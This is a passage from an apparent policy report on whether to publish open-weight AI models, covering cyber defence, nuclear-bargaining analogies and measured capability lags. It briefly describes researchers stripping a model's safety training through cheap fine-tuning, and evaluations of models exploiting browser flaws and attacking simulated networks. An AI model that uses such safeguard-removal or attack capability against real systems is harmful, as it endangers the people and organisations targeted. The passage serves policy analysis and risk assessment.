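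Organisations that own their code and employ people to repair it did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. So the same months helped Mozilla much more than they helped overloaded volunteers, and a longer buffer would not change that unless someone paid the volunteers or sent them help.

Aspen Digital argues that Washington got its priorities wrong in mid-2026 by restricting models before helping operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. The typical time to fully fix a flaw that attackers are known to exploit had risen from 32 to 43 days. The government set up a clearinghouse for reports of flaws, but it was unclear how this would help organisations too poor to act on them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress require, or at least strongly encourage, security checks across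 government and civilian networks, and that it fund weak sectors such as open-source software and local utilities.

Another option is to delay release until the preparation is done. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting developers publish more capable models only as they demonstrate that doing so is safe, and a regulator could include the state of a country's defences in that test. Developers would then have a reason to care whether hospitals get their software repaired. But slow repairs could also delay a release indefinitely, which would be hard to distinguish from the permanent denial that Toner wants to avoid.

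## The case for open release

Toner and Alexander tolerate open models because they doubt a ban would work. Others would favor open release even if a ban could work, because they think the world is safer and freer when many people have capable AI. Some of their arguments apply much more strongly to ordinary models than to dangerous ones.

### The July 2026 letter

Many of them signed an open letter to American policymakers, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies as signatories on 24 July, about a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open models.

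The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask the government not to treat all distillation as theft, though they accept targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think a ban would be wrong because defenders need models about as good as the ones attackers have.

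Most of the signatories stand to make money from open models. Nvidia sells chips no matter whose model runs on them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and startups can build products on open models cheaply. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company earns its money helps predict its position, which fits Anthropic's absence from the list. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since they signed although they too sell mostly closed models. However, they gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

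### More people looking for flaws

The signatories claim that organisations can use open models to find and repair security flaws in their own software. They also claim that outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software.

More teams searching for software flaws might find more of them. Suppose a team has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw this year. If ten teams look independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 65 percent. The chance would be lower if they all used the same model, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. Criminals can also join the search. Someone then has to repair the flaws, and many volunteer maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

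Open models can also reach defenders who would never buy the best hosted ones. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, but small models running on those devices might detect phishing or check logs cheaply. Open models can also keep sensitive data private. When Hugging Face used one to investigate the July break-in, the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

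The comparison with open-source software is weaker for a model's own safeguards. If someone repairs a flaw in a web browser, users install the new version because the flaw endangers them. A missing safeguard in an AI model mostly endangers people other than its user, so an attacker will keep the old version. Outside research can improve the next model, but it cannot fix the copies that attackers already have.

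Closed models have weak safeguards too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could change or withdraw that service for everyone.

### Countries that rent their AI

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) is about countries that have no leading AI developer. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Other countries mostly rent access, and the American order of June 2026 showed that a foreign government can end that access within days.

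Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Few countries could do the same with AI, since the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. An open-weight model is much cheaper insurance, and "no producer government can switch off" a copy a country already has.

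A country that has a model's weights still needs computers to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running such models would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to store the weights in their own countries, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. A stored model also becomes outdated, and the company that published it may not publish the next one.

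An older model would still be good enough for much defensive work, such as reading logs and reviewing code. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want countries to keep open models as a fallback while negotiating for guaranteed access to the best closed ones. This is a strong argument for publishing capable general models, but a weaker one for publishing the best hacking model in the world, since allied governments could give one another's defenders access to that model without giving it to everyone.

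Companies and individuals face a smaller version of the same problem when they depend on a model's developer for access. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Other companies that have the weights can offer the model too.

### Power in a few hands

Users with guaranteed access might still worry about what a few AI companies could do with their power. The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because one breach or hidden defect could affect everyone who uses the model. David Sacks warns about market power as well as regulatory capture, calling the leading closed labs "already a duopoly" in revenue (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

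In *Kimi K3*, an essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks any one company would very likely have trouble safely controlling the world's most important technology, and that open models give more people some influence over how things go.

Open weights limit some kinds of power better than others. A company can't easily charge high prices or impose unpopular rules if its customers can switch to a free model that is nearly as good. But a company that keeps its best model for its own use, or owns a hundred times as many chips as anyone else, keeps that advantage over people who download older models. Governments can keep such an advantage too. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, says the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing other models wouldn't take that model away from them.

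### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may shift risk elsewhere rather than reduce it. If governments offer no supervised alternative, he expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to providers not bound by Western rules. The Next Web similarly argues that restricting a capability "removes it from the people who follow the rules."

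Gomes offers several indicators, none of which measures what happens when a government restricts weights:

- **Chip smuggling.** American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that some buyers evade chip controls, but it doesn't show how many gave up.
- **The growth of open models.** By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs let people run small ones at home. No general ban on open weights caused this growth, so it can't be an example of displacement.
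- **Forbidden tools at work.** Gartner, a research company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is the closest to what Gomes describes. But one disobedient employee is enough for an organisation to count, so the survey can't show whether the bans reduced use.

The displacement argument also applies poorly to open weights. Someone who runs an open model at home is already invisible to its developer. If a ban makes that person switch to hosted access, the authorities can see more than before. Displacement is a better objection to restricting hosted models, because their users might move to open ones.

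The claim that users would move to foreign models has better support. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. If American developers stopped publishing, many universities and startups could switch to a Chinese model, though we can't tell from downloads alone how many would. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and says only that a shift to foreign models may cancel some of the gain.

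### The publisher does not pay for misuse

A company that publishes a model may gain publicity, customers or chip sales, while the victims of misuse bear the damage. Suppose a release earns the developer $20 million, is worth $100 million to users and causes $300 million of expected harm. The developer has a financial reason to publish the model even though society can expect a net loss of $180 million.

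Supporters of openness can reply that developers don't collect most of the benefits either. If the expected harm were only $30 million, a developer that would lose $5 million in sales by publishing a model might withhold it, even though publishing would leave everyone else $70 million better off. The developer's profits are therefore a poor guide to release, since they can lead it to withhold a beneficial model as well as to publish a harmful one.

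Governments could also assign liability for harm caused by AI models. Gomes wants commercial distributors of open models to be liable for foreseeable harm. The European Union's revised product liability directive already covers commercially supplied software, but it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Stout would rather put the responsibility on companies that provide access to models, because they can see how customers behave and can stop misuse most cheaply.

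Stout's proposal could cover the many users who reach the largest open models through cloud companies, but not an attacker who runs a model on private machines. Lawsuits are also a limited deterrent, because a company can't lose more than it owns and no AI developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

### Ordinary benefits and exceptional dangers

Most of the benefits of openness come from ordinary models. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers needs a model that summarises them well. It would lose nothing if the model couldn't help someone make a pandemic virus, so its needs don't justify publishing a model that could. Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but these benefits don't answer his worry about biology.

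The best argument for open release concerns hacking, where withholding a model that finds software flaws also deprives defenders of a valuable tool. The argument is weaker in biology, because few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous help, and those who do could use a hosted model after an identity check.

Lambert also thinks people exaggerate the danger. He wrote in July that the harm from publishing Claude Mythos at that point would have been relatively minor, and that developers' rivals have an incentive to hype the risks of their models. But he thinks a model alone at the frontier, as Mythos was when Anthropic announced it, would pose serious risks if its weights were open, and that it is much safer for closed models to stay several months ahead.

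The letter's signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". If a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm, their position may be close to Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests. If someone has to be hurt first, the protections would come too late for a contagious virus.

### Would open models discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI, has a different complaint, that open weights discourage spending on AI infrastructure. In a post of 17 July, which onusoz (2026) copied in full, he called them "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. A company has to recover the cost of a frontier model from its customers, who may stop paying when a free model catches up. Ball thinks the state will probably end up providing AI as public infrastructure as a result, which he calls "full AI communism". He says that when he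 was in government, people who wanted faster AI progress lobbied him for a federal data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where startups could train models to give away.

Stout replied six days later that private companies already supply plenty of free software. Linux is a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, and companies found other ways to make money as it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business. Customers will keep paying for the most advanced models unless the improvement isn't worth the extra price to them.

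Stout is right that state provision doesn't follow, but Ball's point about investment is harder to dismiss. Many people can improve Linux a little at a time, whereas someone has to pay for a frontier model before anyone can use it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $200 million a month until an open one matches it. With an eight-month lead it brings in $1.6 billion, but with a four-month lead it brings in $800 million, which doesn't cover the cost of training. Lambert thinks K3 shortened the lead from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five.

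The example is too harsh, because customers don't all leave on the day a free rival appears. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, even though DeepSeek had published its R1 model that January. Free competition didn't drive investors away, but they might have invested more without it.

Lambert accepts Ball's economic argument but welcomes the result. He argues that cheaper models would reach more businesses, and that slower progress at the frontier would give people more time to deal with new capabilities. That suits people who think AI is moving too fast, but it fits less well with the letter signatories' claim that open weights will extend American leadership. The companies with the most to lose from free rivals include the ones that now keep America ahead. Lambert also wants the best models to come from the United States and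 expects its larger capital markets to make that happen, but he admits that "it is not a given."

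## When states quietly accept the spread of a dangerous technology

A government may let a dangerous technology spread, even though it would rather nobody else had it, in return for something it wants. The state that acquires the technology might stay below some limit, help with an unrelated problem, or hold back a dangerous technology of its own. On this fourth view, tolerance can be a bargain whose value depends on its terms. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, because governments have spent eighty years deciding which countries' arsenals they could tolerate.

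### Agreement without talks

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his puzzles, two people must meet in New York without speaking beforehand. The usual answer, according to the American Economic Association, is noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. This is no better than one o'clock at the Empire State Building, except that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

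People can also find a focal point when their interests conflict. In another puzzle, two people each write down a share of $100. If the shares total $100 or less, both get what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Each would like more than half, but most people write $50, because someone who claims $60 needs a partner who expects that and will settle for $40.

Schelling used focal points to explain limits in war. The armies in Europe had poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it on each other's troops. A 1925 treaty already banned its use, but Schelling thought the restraint was largely tacit. Both sides can settle on "no gas" without discussion, but to settle on "some gas" they would have to guess how much, where and against whom. So a limit is easier to keep if it marks a difference in kind or follows an obvious boundary such as a river. Game theorists have rarely studied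 focal points since, partly because the idea seemed more sociological than economic. It is still hard to predict which limits two governments will both recognise.

### Keeping a bargain without inspectors

One side may still want to break a limit that both recognise. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one that may arm and one that may respond. Without a deal, the first state arms, and the second may fight, build up its own forces or tolerate the arming. It tolerates the arming if the burden of responding would outweigh the benefit. There is no bargain in that case, because the first state has promised nothing.

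Both states can do better if the first holds back in exchange for better terms. Coe and Vaynman think such deals are rare because inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat also see things that would help an attacker. On their account, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. They find the same trade-off in the years between the two world wars and in the Cold War. The three rivalries together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

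A tacit bargain has no inspectors, since nobody has signed anything that would let them in. Each side has to rely on satellites, spies and the news. Coe and Vaynman work out when a deal can survive on that alone:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The surplus, S, is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the second state can use it to reward the first. G is how much better off the first state would be if it succeeded in arming than if the deal collapsed. An attempt costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the other side's spies notice it with probability τ. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, reduces the value of later payoffs. The left side is the reward that a cheat risks losing, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

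Suppose an attempt costs 1, has a 10 percent chance of success and would bring a gain of 60. Ignoring the discount, the temptation to cheat is 5 (10 percent of 60, minus 1). With a surplus of 20, the deal holds if spies have at least a 17 percent chance of noticing an attempt. With a surplus of 10, the chance must be at least 44 percent. If they are certain to notice, a surplus of 5 is enough. Bargains without inspectors therefore suit acts that are hard to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful arms agreement covered only the building of large warships, which their spies could check.

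Many technologies have civilian uses that make cheating on arms control agreements easier to hide. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of military technology by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they would see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

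In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, the United States had stopped demanding inspections, and agreements followed. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

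Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control has a "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They place cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology in this zone and expect AI to join them. They suggest trying to limit what states do with AI rather than what AI they have, though governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

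### Other countries that will sell

Two states can keep a bargain and still fail to limit a technology if a third will sell it. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes how countries that want a bomb play nuclear suppliers off against one another. A supplier that insists on strict conditions may lose the contract to one that doesn't. The great powers can prevent this by organising suppliers into a cartel with common rules, especially for plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. But rivals find it hard to run a cartel together, and it gets harder as the number of great powers grows.

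Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and only two more states acquired the weapons by 1990. From then until 2014, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up. Gheorghe expects more proliferation as the world returns to several competing great powers.

The dates fit this theory, but ten countries are a small sample. The first seven include the United States, which had nobody to buy from, and great powers such as the Soviet Union and China, which would have tried very hard to get a bomb in any market. The later slowdown may have happened partly because the most determined countries already had one.

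The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nonproliferation even though they were enemies. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to coerce countries that wanted a bomb, and that this was feasible only because most countries complied voluntarily. Each superpower also wanted to keep the other from exploiting its restraint. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), puts more weight on Soviet fears of a West German bomb and on the two sides' growing nuclear parity. He also thinks Cold War strategy clearly took priority when it conflicted with nonproliferation, as it did in Pakistan.

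### Israel's untested bomb

By the late 1960s Israel had probably built its first nuclear weapons. American officials had visited its reactor at Dimona several times and found no proof. They wanted Israel to sign the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member but five would renounce nuclear weapons.

On 26 September 1969 President Richard Nixon met Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, alone at the White House. Neither government has published a record of the conversation, so historians have pieced together the understanding they reached from other documents. Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one. The United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the treaty, and the visits to Dimona ended.

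Israel had already promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to American officials that a country had not introduced a weapon until it had tested or announced it. They thought possession was enough, but Nixon in effect accepted Rabin's meaning. This gave the two governments a limit like "no gas", since a country has either tested or it hasn't, and seismometers and satellites can usually detect a test. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, τ is close to 1, so a modest reward could be enough to keep the bargain.

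Israel has also kept quiet. The historian Avner Cohen describes how military censors make Israeli journalists attribute any mention of the country's nuclear weapons to "foreign sources". The silence was useful to Washington. *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, by Or Rabinowitz, describes similar informal American deals with South Africa and Pakistan. It also describes how American officials feared that a test by a friendly state would embarrass them and damage their wider campaign against proliferation. Arab governments were also under less pressure to respond to a bomb that Israel had never admitted to having.

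Ambiguity may also make it easier for a government to back down. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government caught breaking the rules is more likely to start obeying them if it can deny that it ever broke them. A published limit makes backing down more humiliating.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this success. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, find that the United States first tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb, and turned to acceptance and brokered limits only after that failed. The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* argues that treating these countries' weapons as something to be "managed" weakens the global norm against proliferation.

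It is also uncertain whether Israel did much to calm other countries by leaving its bomb untested. In a review for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Jayita Sarkar points out that Chinese and Indian tests made American policymakers fear that a series of other countries would follow, a fear that Israel's capability never raised. But British and French tests didn't raise it either, so policymakers may have cared more about who had the bomb than about whether it had been tested.

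Other countries may not want an untested arsenal like Israel's. Hymans and Gratias compare two proposed red lines for Iran, a nuclear test and a stockpile of highly enriched uranium big enough for a bomb. The stockpile line makes sense if a country can do without a test. They conclude that Iran was very unlikely to build an arsenal of untested bombs, as Israel had, so they prefer the test line. If they are right, most countries would give up more than Israel did by promising not to test, and they would want more in return.

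Israel may also have broken the bargain. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, characteristic of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that the flash probably had another cause, but many specialists suspect an Israeli test. Confirming one would have been very awkward for President Jimmy Carter, who had brokered Israel's peace treaty with Egypt that year. A government that gains from a bargain has a reason not to look closely at evidence that the other side has broken it.

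### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan because it was building a plant to enrich uranium. In December the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Hal Brands recounts in the H-Diplo/ISSF forum that Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the administration still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell it 40 F-16 fighters.

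The United States did set limits on Pakistan's nuclear program. In 1984 Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent, well short of what a bomb needs. Pakistan passed that level within a few years and kept receiving American aid. The limit was one of degree, like allowing "some gas" in war instead of none, and the machines that enrich uranium to 5 percent can also take it to 90 percent in the same building. A 1985 law set a clearer condition for aid by requiring the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan, and then George H. W. Bush, did so every year through 1989.

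The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon, and the aid stopped. The end of the war may not fully explain this, because Pakistan had also moved closer to a finished weapon. But the United States had overlooked a good deal while it needed Pakistan, and was much less willing to do so afterwards. A state that accepts the spread of a dangerous technology for the sake of an unrelated interest may stop accepting it when that interest ends.

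Pakistan did not test a weapon until May 1998, two weeks after India's tests. If American aid had been what stopped it, we would expect a test soon after the aid was cut off in 1990. Pakistan may have held back mainly because India did, which would be a tacit bargain with India rather than with the United States.

Abdul Qadeer Khan brought designs for enrichment machines home to Pakistan from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology abroad. His network supplied Iran from 1987 and later North Korea and Libya. It also sold Libya drawings of a bomb. Western intelligence agencies exposed the network in 2003, after seizing a shipment bound for Libya. How much the Pakistani government knew is still in dispute.

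According to Rabinowitz and Miller, American officials tried to use their deals to prevent transfers to other states, among other things. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of miles away, but a weapon drawing fits in a briefcase. The limit on testing, which was the easiest to monitor, held for years, while Khan kept breaking the limit on transfers, which was the hardest. His network probably didn't determine whether North Korea got the bomb, since the country's first weapons used plutonium from its own reactor.

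### Armed drones

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of suppliers that other countries later joined. Its members agreed on a strong presumption against exporting any missile or unmanned aircraft that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Reaper, America's main armed drone, exceeded that threshold. The United States sold it to a few close allies but turned down other friendly governments, including Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

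China, which did not belong to the group, sold armed drones to both countries and to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Egypt. Turkey, which did belong, had also failed to buy armed drones from the United States and developed its own. The Turkish drone carries too little to meet the threshold, and its maker has sold it to dozens of countries. In 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would exempt slower drones, including the Reaper, from the strictest rule, and cited Chinese sales as a reason.

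The rule probably had some effect for a few years, since Chinese drones were not always good substitutes for American ones. Jordan put some of its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019. But China had never agreed to hold back, and no one penalized it much for selling. Its behavior influenced American restraint to some extent, but there is little sign of the reverse. Vaynman and Volpe would not have expected a treaty to help, because military drones look much like civilian ones and inspectors in a drone factory could learn a lot about a country's other products.

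### Paying openly for restraint

Governments can also set out the exchange in a treaty. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian plants. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another develop it, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

Vaynman and Volpe explain that countries accepted such intrusive inspections because a nuclear plant is separate from the rest of a country's forces and industry, so inspectors learn little else there. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because the Soviets would then have less reason to attack.

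India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that such cases are exceptional, because a civilian programme makes a secret weapons programme easier for outsiders to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Supplying civilian technology can therefore strengthen restraint, as long as the supplier still has something it can withdraw.

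Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposes an AI version of this exchange in *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI developers to reduce the risks, and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Controlling the supply of advanced chips is an obvious way to do this.

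Chips suit such an exchange better than weights do. A country that breaks its promises can keep using downloaded weights indefinitely, but its chips age, and suppliers can refuse to sell it the next generation. Inspectors can also count chips without reading the code that runs on them, which might avoid some of the espionage problem that makes Vaynman and Volpe pessimistic about AI. But they couldn't determine from a count alone whether someone was using the chips to train a dangerous model.

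### Five conditions

A tacit bargain to accept some spread of a dangerous technology seems to need five things:

1. **Stopping the spread costs the tolerating state more than it thinks this is worth.** Otherwise it would simply stop it. In the 1980s the price of stopping Pakistan would have been its help in Afghanistan.
2. **The tolerating state gains something in return.** If it gets nothing, it has only given up. The gain also has to last, and in Pakistan's case it shrank once the Soviet troops had gone home.
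3. **There is a recognisable limit.** "No tests" gave Israel and the United States a clear one. The weight and range threshold for drones was precise, but manufacturers could build just below it.
4. **Each side can see breaches.** Without inspectors, this limits the bargain to acts that outsiders can detect. Khan's sales went on for more than fifteen years.
5. **The other side would answer a breach.** If Pakistan could pass 5 percent enrichment and keep its aid, it had little reason to take the next limit seriously.

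These conditions are stricter than those for tolerance in general, which needs only the first. Meeting them also doesn't make a bargain good for anyone outside it, such as Israel's neighbours, who had no say in what Nixon and Meir agreed.

### Why weights are harder to bargain over

Model weights meet the fourth condition better than most weapons do, because a release is public. The third condition is harder to meet. "No open weights" would be as clear as "no gas", but both countries would lose the benefits of ordinary open models. "No open weights that help people build weapons" is closer to what they would want, but they would have to negotiate openly to agree on how to test for that. China's proposed export ban on AI hacking tools would raise the same difficulty, since defenders need many of the same abilities.

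A bargain can't allow a dangerous open-weight model to spread to a few trusted countries and no further, because copying the weights costs almost nothing. Nuclear technology was much harder to spread. A.Q. Khan needed workshops, shipping agents and about two decades to supply three countries, and each customer still had to build factories.

Some of the recipients will be criminals or terrorists, who aren't party to any bargain between states. Two governments could still bargain over what each lets its own developers publish, since both have reason to fear such people. The superpowers colluded over the bomb for a somewhat similar reason. But the two governments would also have to worry about developers in third countries, as nuclear suppliers did.

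Finally, nobody can withdraw published weights. The United States could stop Pakistan's aid in 1990, and a state that is still building a bomb may give up when its rivals find out. But by the time anyone notices that a company has published a model, the model has already spread. λ is therefore 1 in Coe and Vaynman's inequality, because the attempt succeeds at once. With the earlier numbers, the surplus needed to deter a breach rises from 5, when detection is certain, to 59. Applying the inequality here is a stretch, because it assumes that success in any one period is unlikely. A government would also probably gain far less from releasing one AI model than from a bomb. If the gain were 6 instead of 60, a surplus of 5 would again be enough.

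The threat of a response could still deter a release. A government might restrain its developers because it expected the other side to respond to a release by publishing its own dangerous model or refusing to sell chips. Publishing a dangerous model would hurt both countries, so the government might not believe that threat. The threat to refuse chip sales is more credible, but only while the government's country still wants to buy the chips and can't get good enough ones elsewhere.

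## How fast capabilities spread and who can use them

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at about three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Neither lag is long enough for a water company to rework its software. But these figures describe general ability on standard tests, and how long an attacker must wait also depends on the task and on whether the attacker can afford and operate the model.

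### Measuring the general lag

Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index. On that index, the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. This standard is lenient toward open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of simulations that allow for the uncertainty. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months.

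Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on the index when it came out on 20 April 2026. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so by the stricter standard it was already at least five months behind. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Epoch says its estimate may be too low because leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and because it can only score models with enough public test results. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's estimate, the gap would grow from four months to nearly eight. But the private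 results may exaggerate the gap, because some testers use outside hosting companies that may run open models badly.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75 percent on a public coding test, compared with 87 percent for Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

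### The lag in hacking

An attacker doesn't need a model that is good at everything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's earlier internal tests, of open models released between January and September 2025, had found a lag of six to ten months.

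The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The tasks range from ones that need no security background to ones that need a decade of experience. The models got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI thinks the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

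The simulated networks have no active defenders, and triggering an alarm carries no penalty. This made the tests easier for open and closed models alike, so it doesn't obviously distort the measured lag between them, though a defended network might show a larger gap between good and mediocre models. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The tests cover only hacking, so they don't measure how long open models take to catch up in biology.

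AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides some early evidence. The two institutes gave Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

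K3 was well behind the best American models but still good enough for some criminals. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

K3's lag varied by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat two of the leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. A government that judged K3 by that result would have wrongly concluded that the buffer for hacking was already over.

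### Why the estimates differ

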